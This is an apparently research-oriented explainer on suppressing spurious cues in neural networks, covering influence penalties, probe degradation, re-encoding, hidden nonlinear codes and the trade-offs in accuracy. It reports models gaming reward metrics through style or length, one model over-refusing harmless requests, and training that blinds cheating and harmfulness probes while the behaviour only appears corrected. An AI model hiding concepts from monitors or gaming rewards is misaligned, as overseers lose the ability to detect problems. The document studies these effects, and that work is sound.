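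A policy could still raise its CRoS score through style alone. Steps that refer to "this result" or "the number above" become confusing out of order, while steps that restate what they need stay clear, so the reward would favour the first style even if the calculations were identical. If Grad-Nec were used as a reward, a policy could similarly raise its score by writing longer reasoning, because Grad-Nec adds up gradients over all the reasoning tokens. If every token had the same gradient, lengthening the reasoning from 100 to 300 tokens after a 100-token prompt would raise the reasoning's share of the total gradient from 50% to 75%, ignoring the answer's tokens.

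## Does a lower influence score mean the model has stopped using the cue?

Not by itself. An influence score measures how the cue reaches the output along one direction, and training can lower the score in several ways:

- The readout stops using the cue. The activation still contains the background, but the output no longer depends on it.
- The earlier layers stop representing the cue, so the readout has nothing to use. This is *erasure*.
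- The earlier layers represent the cue along another direction or in another form, which the readout can still use. This is *re-encoding*.

The score can also be low because it measures influence in the wrong place, as in Heo and colleagues' example, where the slope was zero at every training image but not between them.

### How training rebuilds a cue

Fel and colleagues explain re-encoding with a small linear model. An encoder $W$ turns a core feature $x_c$ and a cue $x_u$ into an activation. A projection $P$ deletes the direction that carries the cue, which has the same effect as an extremely strong penalty on it. A weight vector $w$ then turns what is left into the prediction $\hat y = w^\top P W x$. If training continues with the deletion in place, the part of the encoder that reads the cue, $W_u$, changes at the rate

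$$\dot W_u = -(Pw)\,\mathbb{E}[\delta\, x_u],$$

where $\delta = \hat y - y$ is the error on each example.

The term $\mathbb{E}[\delta\,x_u]$ measures how the task error correlates with the cue. It is zero in a well-trained model, but the deletion removes the cue's contribution to the prediction, so the error becomes correlated with the cue again. The other term, $Pw$, is the part of the readout that remains after the deletion. It is also nonzero, because the model reads the core feature through it. Training therefore starts to rebuild the cue immediately, along the direction the readout already uses for the core feature.

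For example, let $y = x_c + x_u$, where the core feature $x_c$ and the cue $x_u$ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The activation has one coordinate for each feature, and the readout adds them. Deleting the cue's coordinate leaves a prediction of $x_c$ and an error of $-x_u$. If the encoder then adds $c$ times the cue to the core feature's coordinate, the prediction becomes $x_c + c\,x_u$. At $c = 0$, the derivative of half the mean squared error with respect to $c$ is $-1$, so a training step of size 0.1 raises $c$ to 0.1. Further steps raise $c$ until the prediction is $x_c + x_u$ again. The measured influence along the deleted coordinate stays at zero throughout.

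Training pushes the model to rebuild its reliance on the cue only while the model's error is correlated with the cue. When the bird and the background always agree, the model can eventually fit the labels using the bird alone, and training stops pushing it back toward the background. This doesn't happen with a cue as informative as the surgeon's ink, so training keeps pushing the model to use it.

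The length of training also matters. Fel and colleagues analyze a case where the cue has a correlation of 0.95 with a core feature and the readout stays fixed. At first the model recovers by using both features more, and later it slowly shifts weight from the core feature back to the cue. When the weight on the core feature peaks, the model has undone about 98% of the increase in loss with 53% of its original reliance on the cue. If the cue were unrelated to the core feature, the same recovery would require 86% of the original reliance. If training runs to convergence, all the reliance returns in both cases.

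### Recomputing the direction

Re-encoding also occurs in real networks. Fel and colleagues trained all of DINOv2 on Waterbirds and kept penalising the background direction computed at the start. Worst-group accuracy rose, but the actual background direction moved away from the penalised one.

The remedy is to recompute the direction during training. With the gradient × input penalty at the last layer and a new direction every 50 steps, worst-group accuracy rose from about 85% to about 95% after the first recomputation and stayed there. Both figures come from the same runs, so they don't compare a fixed direction with a recomputed one. Each recomputation sharply reduced both the measured influence of the background and how strongly the model represented it. With 5,000 steps between recomputations, both could grow back, and accuracy dropped for a while after each recomputation.

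The interval therefore has to be short compared with the time re-encoding takes. That time depends on the learning rate and on how much the model could still lower its task loss by using the cue.

### A code that linear probes miss

Updating the deleted direction frequently can cause a different problem. Fel and colleagues trained a small network with one ReLU block before the deletion and one after it, and recomputed the direction at regular intervals. The best possible accuracy on the task was 80.6% with the cue and 65.2% without it.

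With 20 or more steps between updates, the network rebuilt the cue along a new direction each time, and a new linear probe explained 90–93% of the cue's variance. With 10 steps or fewer, a linear probe explained at most 1.4%, but the network still used the cue. Its accuracy just after a fresh deletion was 80%, which is impossible without using the cue, and a nonlinear probe explained 99% of the cue's variance. These figures come from a single run. In a similar experiment with five runs, updating every 20 steps was frequent enough to produce this nonlinear encoding, so the safe interval depends on the details.

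The network had stored the cue roughly as a product with the core features. Suppose that the core feature $c$ and the cue $u$ are each $+1$ or $-1$, and that the activation contains $c$ and $p = cu$:

| $c$ | $u$ | $p$ |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 |

If all four combinations are equally common, the average of $p$ is zero for both values of the cue, so the difference of means is zero and no linear probe can detect the cue. But a later layer can recover the cue by multiplying again, since $cp = c^2u = u$. ReLU units can do this multiplication because, for these values, $cp = \tfrac12\big(|c + p| - |c - p|\big)$, and $|x| = \max(0, x) + \max(0, -x)$.

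A linear readout can't decode such a product. When Fel and colleagues removed the block after the deletion and kept updating the direction, accuracy fell to about 50%. So this kind of hidden code is a concern mainly when nonlinear layers follow the layer where the researchers intervene.

Something similar happened on Waterbirds with LEACE, a method that changes the activations so that linear probes can't read a concept from them. At an intermediate layer of DINOv2, a new linear probe for the background had an AUROC of 0.59. The AUROC is the chance that the probe ranks a random image with the cue above a random image without it, so guessing gives 0.5. But a nonlinear probe scored above 0.98, and linear probes could read the background again two layers later. With each of the influence penalties, by contrast, even the original direction still had an AUROC of at least 0.98 at the same layer.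 So far, the evidence for hidden codes comes from methods that delete information, not from penalties on influence.

### Why gradient × input can erase the cue

A model can satisfy an influence penalty by not using its representation of the background or by not representing the background, and the penalty's formula affects which happens. Let $k$ be the slope of the score along the background direction and $a$ the activation's coordinate along it. The plain gradient penalty is $k^2$, which does not contain $a$, so with a ReLU readout it does little to change the earlier layers.

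The gradient × input penalty is $(ka)^2$, where $a$ is the background's coordinate and $k$ is the output's sensitivity to it. Training can reduce the penalty by shrinking either factor. The penalty's derivative is $2ka^2$ with respect to $k$ and $2k^2a$ with respect to $a$. For $k = 2$ and $a = 0.5$, these are 1 and 4, so the push to shrink the coordinate is four times as strong as the push to reduce the output's sensitivity to it. Integrated gradients and deletion scores also depend on the coordinate, so shrinking it can lower them too.

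Fel and colleagues saw this difference when they applied the penalties at the last layer. With the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and added noise, the original background direction still detected the background almost perfectly. With the most accurate penalties, its detection fell to near chance, and a new nonlinear probe also failed to detect the background. Under gradient × input, the average activations for birds of the same class became the same on land and on water. The nonlinear probe was more powerful than the readout, so the readout probably couldn't find the background either.

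Researchers can prevent this by treating the coordinate as a constant when they differentiate the penalty, so that only the slope receives a gradient. When Fel and colleagues let part of the coordinate's gradient through, the background stayed readable up to a threshold and then abruptly became unreadable. The threshold was lower for stronger penalties.

Erasing a concept is harmless if nobody needs it. A bird classifier, for example, doesn't need to represent the background. But a language model has to detect harmful requests to refuse them, and a developer who wants to monitor the model for sycophancy or cheating needs those concepts to stay readable.

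### What happens to the original probe

In the sycophancy experiment with the OLMo models, the penalty partly moved the concept away from its original direction. That direction's AUROC fell from 0.981 to 0.931 during training, while at every step a new linear probe perfectly separated the replies that gave in from those that held firm. This test was easy, though, because each kind of reply came from five fixed templates, and the new probe may have learned to recognise their wording.

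The reinforcement-learning experiments used presence scores, so they don't directly test influence penalties. They do show that the results depend heavily on whether gradients flow through the probe. Without those gradients, the activations can still change, but only as a side effect.

In the Countdown game, Fel and colleagues tested the probe for forbidden file access before and after 150 updates. They used balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on forbidden and permitted actions:

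| | Original probe | New linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.98 | – |
| Gradients through the probe | 0.57 | 0.97–0.98 |
| No gradients through the probe | 0.87–0.90 | 0.97–0.98 |

All versions had almost stopped the cheating, so the model's behaviour didn't reveal that one of them had made the probe almost useless. Because the test texts came from the original model, the results show that the trained models still represent the old way of cheating, but not that a probe would detect a new one.

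Results for harmfulness were similar, with one run per setting. When gradients passed through the probe, its AUROC fell from 0.87 to between 0.58 and 0.64 within 50 updates, while a new linear probe scored 0.84–0.86. When the same probe only supplied a reward, its AUROC stayed at 0.84–0.86. After 400 updates with gradients, the original probe for Mistral scored 0.30, so it usually ranked harmful answers below safe ones. New linear probes still worked, and nonlinear ones were only slightly better.

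The damage also spread to other layers. The researchers applied the loss at layer 19, but old probes lost accuracy from about layer 6 onwards, so another old probe in the same network may not be an independent check.

The score in this experiment could also fall for a trivial reason. The training procedure ignored words whose activations were more than twice as large as usual. Training through the probe made the activations grow until some words passed that limit and stopped counting towards the loss, whatever they expressed.

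A probe can still work after the concept's direction changes, so researchers have to test the probe itself. In one run where gradients did not flow through the probe, the difference of means for harmfulness rotated by about 50°, but the original probe still had an AUROC of 0.84.

### When explanations and behaviour disagree

Researchers used to rely more on heatmaps to check whether a model had stopped using a cue. In *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) began by assuming that a network which generalises well would also have heatmaps that highlight the right region, and tested this with several training methods that use masks of the relevant part of each image.

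The assumption held on artificial images. The task was to tell one cross from two. In the training images, a small box in one of the bottom corners indicated the answer. In the test images, the box was in the opposite corner, so a network that used it would always be wrong. Networks whose heatmaps overlapped more with the crosses also classified the test images better.

On chest X-rays the relationship did not hold. In one task, 90% of the training patients with an enlarged heart came from one of two X-ray collections, and in the test set the proportions were reversed. In the other task, pneumonia was correlated in the same way with whether the X-rays passed through the patient front to back or back to front. The table gives the AUROC on the test images and the overlap between the integrated gradients heatmap and the mask, where an overlap of 1 is a perfect match.

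| Training | Heart, AUROC | Heart, overlap | Pneumonia, AUROC | Pneumonia, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Pixels outside the mask shuffled | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| Matching activations with and without shuffling | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| Penalty on the gradient of the difference between class scores | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| Pixel-gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

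For pneumonia, matching the activations gave the best predictions and the worst heatmaps. The penalty on the difference between class scores improved the heatmaps slightly, but with it the network did no better than guessing.

One possible reason is that the cue was also present inside the mask. X-rays from different hospitals can differ everywhere, including over the heart and lungs, and penalising the surrounding pixels cannot stop a network from using those differences. The mask for the heart task was also just a circle that hid the edges of the image. Viviano and colleagues used small datasets with large differences between training and test images, and they caution against concluding that heatmaps and generalisation are never related.

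A more recent experiment on text found a similar disagreement. Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BERT, are you paying attention?*, penalised language models when their attention differed from the words people had marked as reasons for a label. They planted a cue in some of the 500 training film reviews by changing the punctuation to exclamation marks in positive reviews and question marks in negative ones. They then tested the models on reviews with the two marks swapped.

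When a quarter of the training reviews contained the cue, BERT's F1 score on the reversed reviews was 0.07 after ordinary training and 0.27 with the penalty. A penalty that pulled attention towards random words gave 0.09. DeBERTa, a related model that relied less on the punctuation, scored 0.51 after ordinary training, 0.52 with random words and at best 0.73 with human-marked words.

The penalty thus made the models somewhat less reliant on the cue. But explanations from SHAP, a method that estimates how much each word contributes to a prediction, matched the human-marked words no better after training than before. Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest that the penalty changed the models' decisions only subtly, that SHAP is not sensitive enough to detect the change, or both.

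Their results also give reason not to treat the attention pattern itself as evidence. When half of the training reviews contained the cue, BERT's best score on the reversed reviews was still only 0.07. On data without a planted cue, using random words as the target often improved accuracy as much as using human-marked ones, probably because the penalty added noise that reduced overfitting. A gain in accuracy therefore doesn't show that a model has learned to use the right words unless it exceeds the gain from a random target.

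### Tests that can settle the question

Probes alone can't show whether the model relies on the cue. The table gives the expected result of each test, assuming the probes are trained well and the edit changes only the cue.

| What training did | Original probe | New linear probe | New nonlinear probe | Output when the cue changes in the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readout ignores the cue | works | works | works | stays the same |
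| Cue erased | fails | fails | fails | stays the same |
| Cue moved to a new direction | gets worse | works | works | changes if the readout uses the cue |
| Cue hidden in a product | fails | fails | works | changes if later layers decode it |

An *input swap*, such as showing the same bird on another background, is the most direct test of whether the model relies on the cue. However, it tests only the changes that somebody thought to make.

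*Held-out groups* are test examples in which the cue and the label disagree. They require no editing, and worst-group accuracy shows how much harm the cue still does. But this accuracy can improve for reasons other than reduced use of the cue, as it partly did when BERT answered "implies" less often after neuron masking. The Waterbirds test of Fel and colleagues largely avoids this problem because every test bird appears on both backgrounds.

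*Refitted probes* show whether a cue is still present and whether the penalised direction is out of date. If a new probe or a new difference of means finds the cue elsewhere, researchers can measure its influence there with a swap. They can also delete the new direction and test the model on data where the cue helps. If the model still beats the best accuracy possible without the cue, as the small network did, it must be using the cue in a form that the deletion missed. Researchers usually don't know that best accuracy and have to estimate it by training a model on data without the cue.

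By these standards, the main results for penalties on a direction hold up well. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was too high for the model to be relying much on the background, and the OLMo models gave in when challenged about as rarely as they did before preference training. The results for penalties on pixel gradients are weaker, because Chang and colleagues found that a strong penalty could improve the heatmaps without improving accuracy on images with misleading backgrounds.

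### The dispute over training on internals

AI safety researchers disagree about whether to train on a model's internals at all. Critics see interpretability tools as a held-out test set. If developers train only on a model's outputs, they can still look for problems in its written reasoning and then in its activations. If they also train on the activations and the bad behaviour disappears, they can't tell whether the problem is gone or the tool has stopped detecting it, and they have nothing deeper to inspect. Critics also expect companies to adopt any method that appears to stop cheating unless someone has proved that it hides the problem. They think companies should adopt such a method only after someone has proved that it doesn't.

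The experiments support part of this objection. Training through a probe can ruin that probe, and sometimes probes at other layers, while the model's behaviour looks corrected. In the small network, repeated deletion even made a cue that the model still used undetectable by any linear probe. Readings from a probe used in training are therefore poor evidence that the training worked.

One reply is that the risk depends on the method. All training optimises an imperfect measure of what people want, and it tends to find the easiest solution. A penalty can therefore work even if it can be evaded, as long as evading it is harder than learning the intended solution. This fits Waterbirds, where the network can easily use the bird instead of the background.

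The comparison of training with and without gradients also supports this reply. So far, using a probe only as a reward does not appear to be worse than training through it. Some critics suspect it could be, because the model might learn to evade many probes at once. In the longest harmfulness runs, with 400 and 1,000 updates, a reward from a frozen copy of the model left the original probe's AUROC at 0.85 and 0.86. The training pressure instead produced the repetitive, moralising text described earlier.

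Defenders disagree about recomputing probes during training. Some are wary of it because it pushes the model to make the concept harder for any probe to read, whereas training against a fixed probe degrades only that probe. Results from the small network support that worry. But in the harmfulness experiment, refitting the probe after each of 50 updates did no more damage to the original probe than keeping it fixed, and a new linear probe still worked afterwards. On Waterbirds, recomputing the direction allowed the penalty to keep up as the model re-encoded the cue.

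The other main reply is that developers can keep some interpretability checks out of training. For example, a nonlinear probe may work where a linear one fails. The evidence for this reply is encouraging but narrow. New linear probes recovered the concept in the sycophancy, cheating and harmfulness experiments, and a nonlinear probe recovered it where LEACE had hidden it from linear ones. But in each case the researchers knew which concept to look for and had labelled examples of it. Developers looking for a problem that nobody has noticed would not know which concept to look for or have labelled examples.

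Most of these results come from Fel and colleagues, who tested their own method and work at Goodfire, which develops interpretability tools. Their largest model had 32 billion parameters, and they say it is still unclear whether concepts will stay as readable in frontier models and much longer training runs. They also warn that their list of ways to evade a penalty may be incomplete. For example, a model could combine the cue with several core features at once, or spread it over many layers or word positions that none of the probes in these experiments covered.

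## What does suppressing a cue cost in task accuracy?

Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable if the cue carries information about the label that nothing else in the input supplies. Suppose a core feature matches the label in 80% of examples and a cue in 95%, and their errors are independent. Only the cue matches the label in $0.95 \times 0.20 = 19\%$ of examples, and only the core feature does in $0.05 \times 0.80 = 4\%$. The most accurate model therefore follows the cue whenever the two disagree. It gets 95% accuracy on data like the training data and 0% on the examples where the cue and label disagree. A model that uses only the core feature gets 80% on both.

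A perfect influence penalty would turn the first model into the second, lowering accuracy on familiar data by 15 points. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the rate $q$ at which the cue matches the label in deployment. The first model's accuracy is $q$ and the second's is still 80%, so the penalty raises accuracy when $q$ is below 80%. At $q = 50\%$, the gain is 30 points. A test set from the same source as the training data shows only the loss, because $q$ is still 95% there.

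*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) gives a more general version for models that predict a number. Let $h$ be the model's prediction and $\bar h$ the same prediction averaged over the values of the cue, with the core features held fixed. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(h - y)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(\bar h - y)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(h - \bar h)^2\big].$$

The last term is the extra error from relying on the cue. For example, if the cue randomly moves the prediction up or down by 0.5, it adds 0.25 to the mean squared error. The formula holds only if, when the model is in use, the cue carries no information about $y$ beyond what the core features provide.

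The unavoidable loss of accuracy can also be close to zero. In Waterbirds, the bird alone nearly always determines the label. The OLMo models kept the benchmark gains of preference training because giving in to users does not help with those benchmarks. Where the cue does help, resisting it lowers accuracy. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) reports that image models with feature extractors trained on clean data resisted shortcuts better but made more errors on fully skewed datasets.

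### Avoidable costs

A badly estimated direction can make a penalty suppress the core feature along with the cue. In the earlier linear example, penalising the cue's weight with $\lambda = 3$ reduced the error on data with a reversed cue from 2.08 to 0.80. Now suppose that researchers estimate the cue's direction as $(0.6, 0.8)$, with the core feature's coordinate first. This is 37° away from the true direction, about as far off as the probe in the earlier example. The solution becomes

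$$(w_c, w_u) = \frac{(0.27,\; 0.67)}{1 + 0.69\,\lambda}.$$

Both weights shrink by the same factor, so the cue keeps 2.5 times the weight of the core feature however large $\lambda$ is. At $\lambda = 3$, the error with a reversed cue is 1.28, worse than always predicting the average label. As $\lambda$ grows, the model's predictions approach that average. The direction is an unlucky one because its components, 0.6 and 0.8, are also the two features' covariances with the label, but smaller errors in the direction cause a milder form of the same problem.

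Even a correct direction can also overlap with useful features if the network represents them in similar ways. Deleting such a direction can greatly reduce accuracy. When Dreyer and colleagues removed the direction for hidden bits from EfficientNet-B0's activations, without retraining the layers after it, accuracy on clean skin-lesion images fell from 84.2% to 19.7%. A penalty does less damage because the later layers can adjust as it takes effect.

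Overall accuracy may barely change when suppressing a cue harms only a few classes or kinds of input. Penalising the timestamp for every class lowered accuracy on digital clocks and similar classes, which are a small part of ImageNet's thousand. In the harmlessness experiment, suppressing the cue led the model to refuse harmless requests.

Even with the right direction, a penalty that is too strong can stop the model from responding to the bird as well as the background. In the single-unit example, the score was $s = u\max(0, pb + qg)$ with $u = 2$ and $p = q = 0.5$, and a penalty strength of 0.1 lowered the background weight $q$ slightly. With $\lambda = 10$, the derivative of the total loss with respect to $q$ is 39.8, so a step of size 0.1 takes $q$ from 0.5 to about $-3.5$. For a waterbird on water, the input to the unit is now negative, so the score is zero and no longer responds to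 either the background or the bird. The penalty is also zero, so this image provides no gradient to undo the change.

These problems help explain why accuracy on images with the cue first rises with $\lambda$ and then falls. Increasing $\lambda$ at first mainly reduces reliance on the cue. Past some point, little of that reliance is left to remove, and further increases mostly damage useful features. In Dreyer and colleagues' tests on VGG-16, the heatmaps highlighted the cue least near the $\lambda$ where accuracy peaked. Above that value, the heatmaps for brightness and hidden bits no longer made sense. Weak penalties took more epochs to have an effect, and with very strong ones accuracy kept falling as training continued.

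### Accuracy with and without the cue

Dreyer and colleagues measured accuracy on clean images and on images with the cue, before and after applying their penalty, RR-ClArC. For the first three datasets below, they added the cue to every one of the test images with the cue themselves. For hair colour, the cue is a visible collar, which is correlated with hair that isn't blond, and they used photographs that already showed collars. The figures are percentages.

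| Task and cue | Network | Clean images | Images with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bone age, brightness | VGG-16 | 78.8 → 78.8 | 49.8 → 77.7 |
| | ResNet-18 | 75.1 → 71.1 | 46.3 → 74.2 |
| | EfficientNet-B0 | 78.2 → 77.6 | 44.3 → 70.3 |
| Skin lesions, hidden bits | VGG-16 | 76.2 → 74.3 | 34.9 → 57.0 |
| | ResNet-18 | 81.8 → 78.5 | 56.8 → 71.2 |
| | EfficientNet-B0 | 84.2 → 78.7 | 62.9 → 75.6 |
| ImageNet, timestamp | VGG-16 | 68.7 → 68.5 | 43.5 → 62.6 |
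| | ResNet-18 | 66.7 → 66.5 | 52.9 → 64.0 |
| | EfficientNet-B0 | 73.9 → 73.9 | 53.2 → 70.8 |
| Hair colour, collar | VGG-16 | 93.7 → 93.6 | 82.8 → 92.6 |
| | ResNet-18 | 96.8 → 95.8 | 58.3 → 75.3 |
| | EfficientNet-B0 | 96.6 → 92.0 | 58.3 → 77.6 |

On average, the penalty lowered accuracy by 1.8 points on clean images and raised it by 18.7 points on images with the cue. For VGG-16 on bone age, it did not lower accuracy on clean images. The largest drop was 5.5 points, for EfficientNet-B0 on skin lesions, where accuracy on images with the cue rose by 12.7 points. In that case, the penalty raises overall accuracy only if more than about 30% of the images the model is used on contain the cue, since $0.30 \times 12.7 \approx 0.70 \times 5.5$. For ResNet-18 on bone age, that threshold is about 13%.

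The standard errors are about one point or less for most of these figures, but two to three points for hair colour, so the 4.6-point loss there could be partly noise. The loss on skin lesions is too large to be explained by noise.

### Removing a redundant cue

Removing a cue can reduce accuracy even if the core features contain all the cue's information. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) shows this for linear models with fewer training examples than features. In its smallest example, the target is $y = 2z_1 + 2z_2$ and the cue is $s = z_1 + \alpha z_2$. The only training example has $z = (1, 0)$, $s = 1$ and $y = 2$.

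Many sets of weights fit this example, and training picks the smallest. Without the cue, the model puts a weight of 2 on $z_1$ and none on $z_2$, which was zero in the training example. With the cue, it puts a weight of 1 on $z_1$ and 1 on $s$. Since $s$ includes $\alpha z_2$, the second model predicts $2z_1 + \alpha z_2$. If $\alpha$ is between 0 and 4, this is closer to the truth than ignoring $z_2$, so removing the cue increases the error.

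Removing the cue can affect groups differently. Suppose the target also includes $2z_3$, the cue is $z_1 + 2z_2 - 2z_3$, and the training example has $z_3 = 0$. The model with the cue then has the right weight on $z_2$, but its weight on $z_3$ is $-2$ instead of 2. Removing the cue hurts groups that vary mostly in $z_2$ and helps groups that vary mostly in $z_3$. (Khani and Liang's description of this example swaps the two groups, but the weights imply this order.) Balancing the data doesn't determine whether removal helps either. Khani and Liang prove that the values of the cue and the target alone don't generally determine this.

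Removing one cue can also increase reliance on another. If two cues both equal 1 in the single training example, the smallest weights that fit it are 2/3 each for $z_1$ and the two cues. Without the first cue, the weight on the second rises to 1. Khani and Liang found that removing hair colour as a cue in photographs of celebrities made a model less robust to whether the person wore earrings. A penalty on one direction could have the same effect, so researchers should measure the influence of other known cues before and after training.

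Removing the cue lowered average accuracy on photographs of faces, online comments and an artificial set of digits, although the change in individual groups ranged from a 30% gain to a 7% loss. Khani and Liang recovered most of the average loss with *self-training*. They trained a model with the cue, used it to label more examples, then trained a model without the cue on the enlarged dataset. In the small example, the first model would label the new input $z = (0, 1)$ as $\alpha$, so the second would learn the weight $\alpha$ on $z_2$ without seeing the cue. The final model was about as accurate as the one with the cue and did not change its answer when the cue changed. But it also learns the first model's mistakes, for instance when $\alpha$ is far from 2.

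### Choosing the penalty strength

In the 80% and 95% example, choosing $\lambda$ by average accuracy would favour no penalty if the validation data contained the same cue. Researchers therefore usually choose $\lambda$ by worst-group accuracy, which requires a class label and a cue label for every validation image, and enough images in which the two disagree. Fel and colleagues used a version of Waterbirds with no counterexamples in the training set, but even then they had a validation set of 256 birds, each shown on both backgrounds.

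The search for a good $\lambda$ can be long. Dreyer and colleagues tried 22 values between 50 and $10^{12}$. The best value for ResNet-18 was $5 \times 10^8$ on hair colour and $10^{11}$ on skin lesions, so a setting that works on one dataset may be 200 times too weak on another.

Delzer and Bender found the same problem in their re-test of RR-ClArC. They searched over $\lambda$ from 0.1 to $10^7$, the layer, the method of computing the direction and other settings. Good settings did not transfer between datasets, or even between two versions of one dataset. In most of their datasets, each rare group had only two validation images, so a model's measured accuracy on that group could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Suppose 20 settings all give models with a true accuracy of 50% on such a group. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one model gets both images right is $1 - 0.75^{20}$,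 or 99.7%. The problem was smaller for methods with fewer settings to tune.

They also repeated the experiment with cue labels from *spectral relevance analysis*, which groups images with similar heatmaps. The table gives RR-ClArC's accuracy in per cent, averaged over the four groups defined by class and cue.

| Dataset | Before correction | True cue labels | Labels from heatmaps |
|---|---|---|---|
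| Artificial squares, two rare groups | 51.1 | 79.6 | 86.8 |
| Artificial squares, one rare group | 68.1 | 92.4 | 90.4 |
| Smiling faces with a watermark | 51.3 | 68.7 | 57.0 |
| Tissue slides from two hospitals | 75.4 | 75.1 | 75.8 |
| Ovarian follicles | 72.5 | 79.8 | 68.8 |

On the follicles, choosing settings with the imperfect labels gave a worse model than no correction. On the faces, one of the 20 models with the highest validation scores did nearly as well on test images as the model chosen with true labels, but the researchers chose a different one because the validation labels were faulty. The heatmap method produced usable labels for only five of the nine datasets, and the researchers usually had to pick out the clusters in those by eye. Of the face images the method assigned to one of the rare groups, only 20% had the right cue label.

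### Choosing without labelled groups

Many methods that are said to work without group labels still use them after training, to select the final model. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) compares a range of methods and selects the final version of each by worst-group accuracy, which requires group labels, even for methods that train without them.

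*ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also uses labelled validation groups. During training, the method splits the images into two halves according to how much closer each activation is to the average of its own class than to the average of the other class. Images close to the other class are more likely to contain a misleading cue, so the method trains the network to work well on both halves. The researchers then refit the last layer on balanced validation data before choosing among saved versions of the network, because a network with good internal features can score badly with its original last layer. Average worst-group accuracy was 87.0%, compared with 83.9% for the best earlier method with the same access to labels. Anyone planning to refit the readout after using an influence penalty should likewise compare values of $\lambda$ after the refit.

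There are several ways to choose settings without labelled groups, but each needs something else:

- *Comparing the two losses.* Ross and colleagues' rule of making the penalty about as large as the task loss needs no extra data. It gives a starting point for the search rather than evidence that the model ignores the cue.
- *Matched pairs.* Researchers can show the model the same input with and without the cue and count how often its answer changes. They can then take the smallest $\lambda$ that keeps this rate below a chosen tolerance. No class labels are necessary, but a model that always gives the same answer would also pass, so they still have to check accuracy.
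- *A teacher's judgements.* In counterfactual distillation, researchers can use the share of edits that the teacher accepts as real changes of class. Delzer and Bender chose the length of training this way and improved the average over groups on eight of their nine datasets. On the ninth, the average stayed at 75.4% while worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%.

A higher learning rate may also reduce reliance on spurious cues without anyone having to identify them. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, found that higher rates improved accuracy on data without the spurious correlation, across several datasets and types of network. They attribute this partly to confident mistakes on training examples that contradict the cue, which lead to large corrections to the model. Such examples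 made up 2.5% to 10% of the training data in their artificial and partly artificial datasets. This explanation does not apply when the cue matches the label in every training example, and choosing the learning rate still requires some test of robustness.

### When to keep a cue

Eliminating a cue's influence is not always best. Suppose a model has two core features, each right 80% of the time, and a cue, all with independent errors. The core features are both right in 64% of examples, both wrong in 4%, and in conflict in the other 32%. If the model used the cue only to break these ties, its accuracy would be $0.64 + 0.32q$, where $q$ is again how often the cue matches the label in use.

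| Cue matches the label | Follow the cue | Use it to break ties | Core features only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95.0% | 94.4% | 80.0% |
| 80% | 80.0% | 89.6% | 80.0% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 0% | 0.0% | 64.0% | 80.0% |

The tie-breaking model does better than the core features alone whenever the cue matches the label more than half the time, and it loses only 0.6 points on the training distribution. A moderate $\lambda$ could produce such a model by reducing the cue's weight without eliminating it. But choosing by worst-group accuracy would favour the core features alone, because the last row is the accuracy on examples where the cue is wrong. That choice makes sense if such examples could become common or if mistakes on them are especially harmful, but it gives up almost ten points of average accuracy if the cue will probably keep matching the label 80% of the time.

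A cue can also have one part that stays informative and another that does not. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* notes that features which change between settings may still carry some valid information, and that its argument for removing reliance on them applies only to the part that loses its relation to the target. The rating in a film review is a similar case, which is why Bansal and Sharma aimed to preserve its estimated effect instead of setting it to zero. If a cue is useful for only some classes, a class-specific penalty can leave it available for those classes.

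A cue can be worth suppressing even if it predicts the labels reliably. A chest drain may remain an excellent predictor of a collapsed lung in every hospital without helping to find untreated patients. An employer may likewise want a résumé screener to ignore gender even if gender would continue to predict past hiring decisions. In such cases, accuracy on historical labels measures the wrong goal, so a drop in that accuracy is not a good reason to keep the cue.
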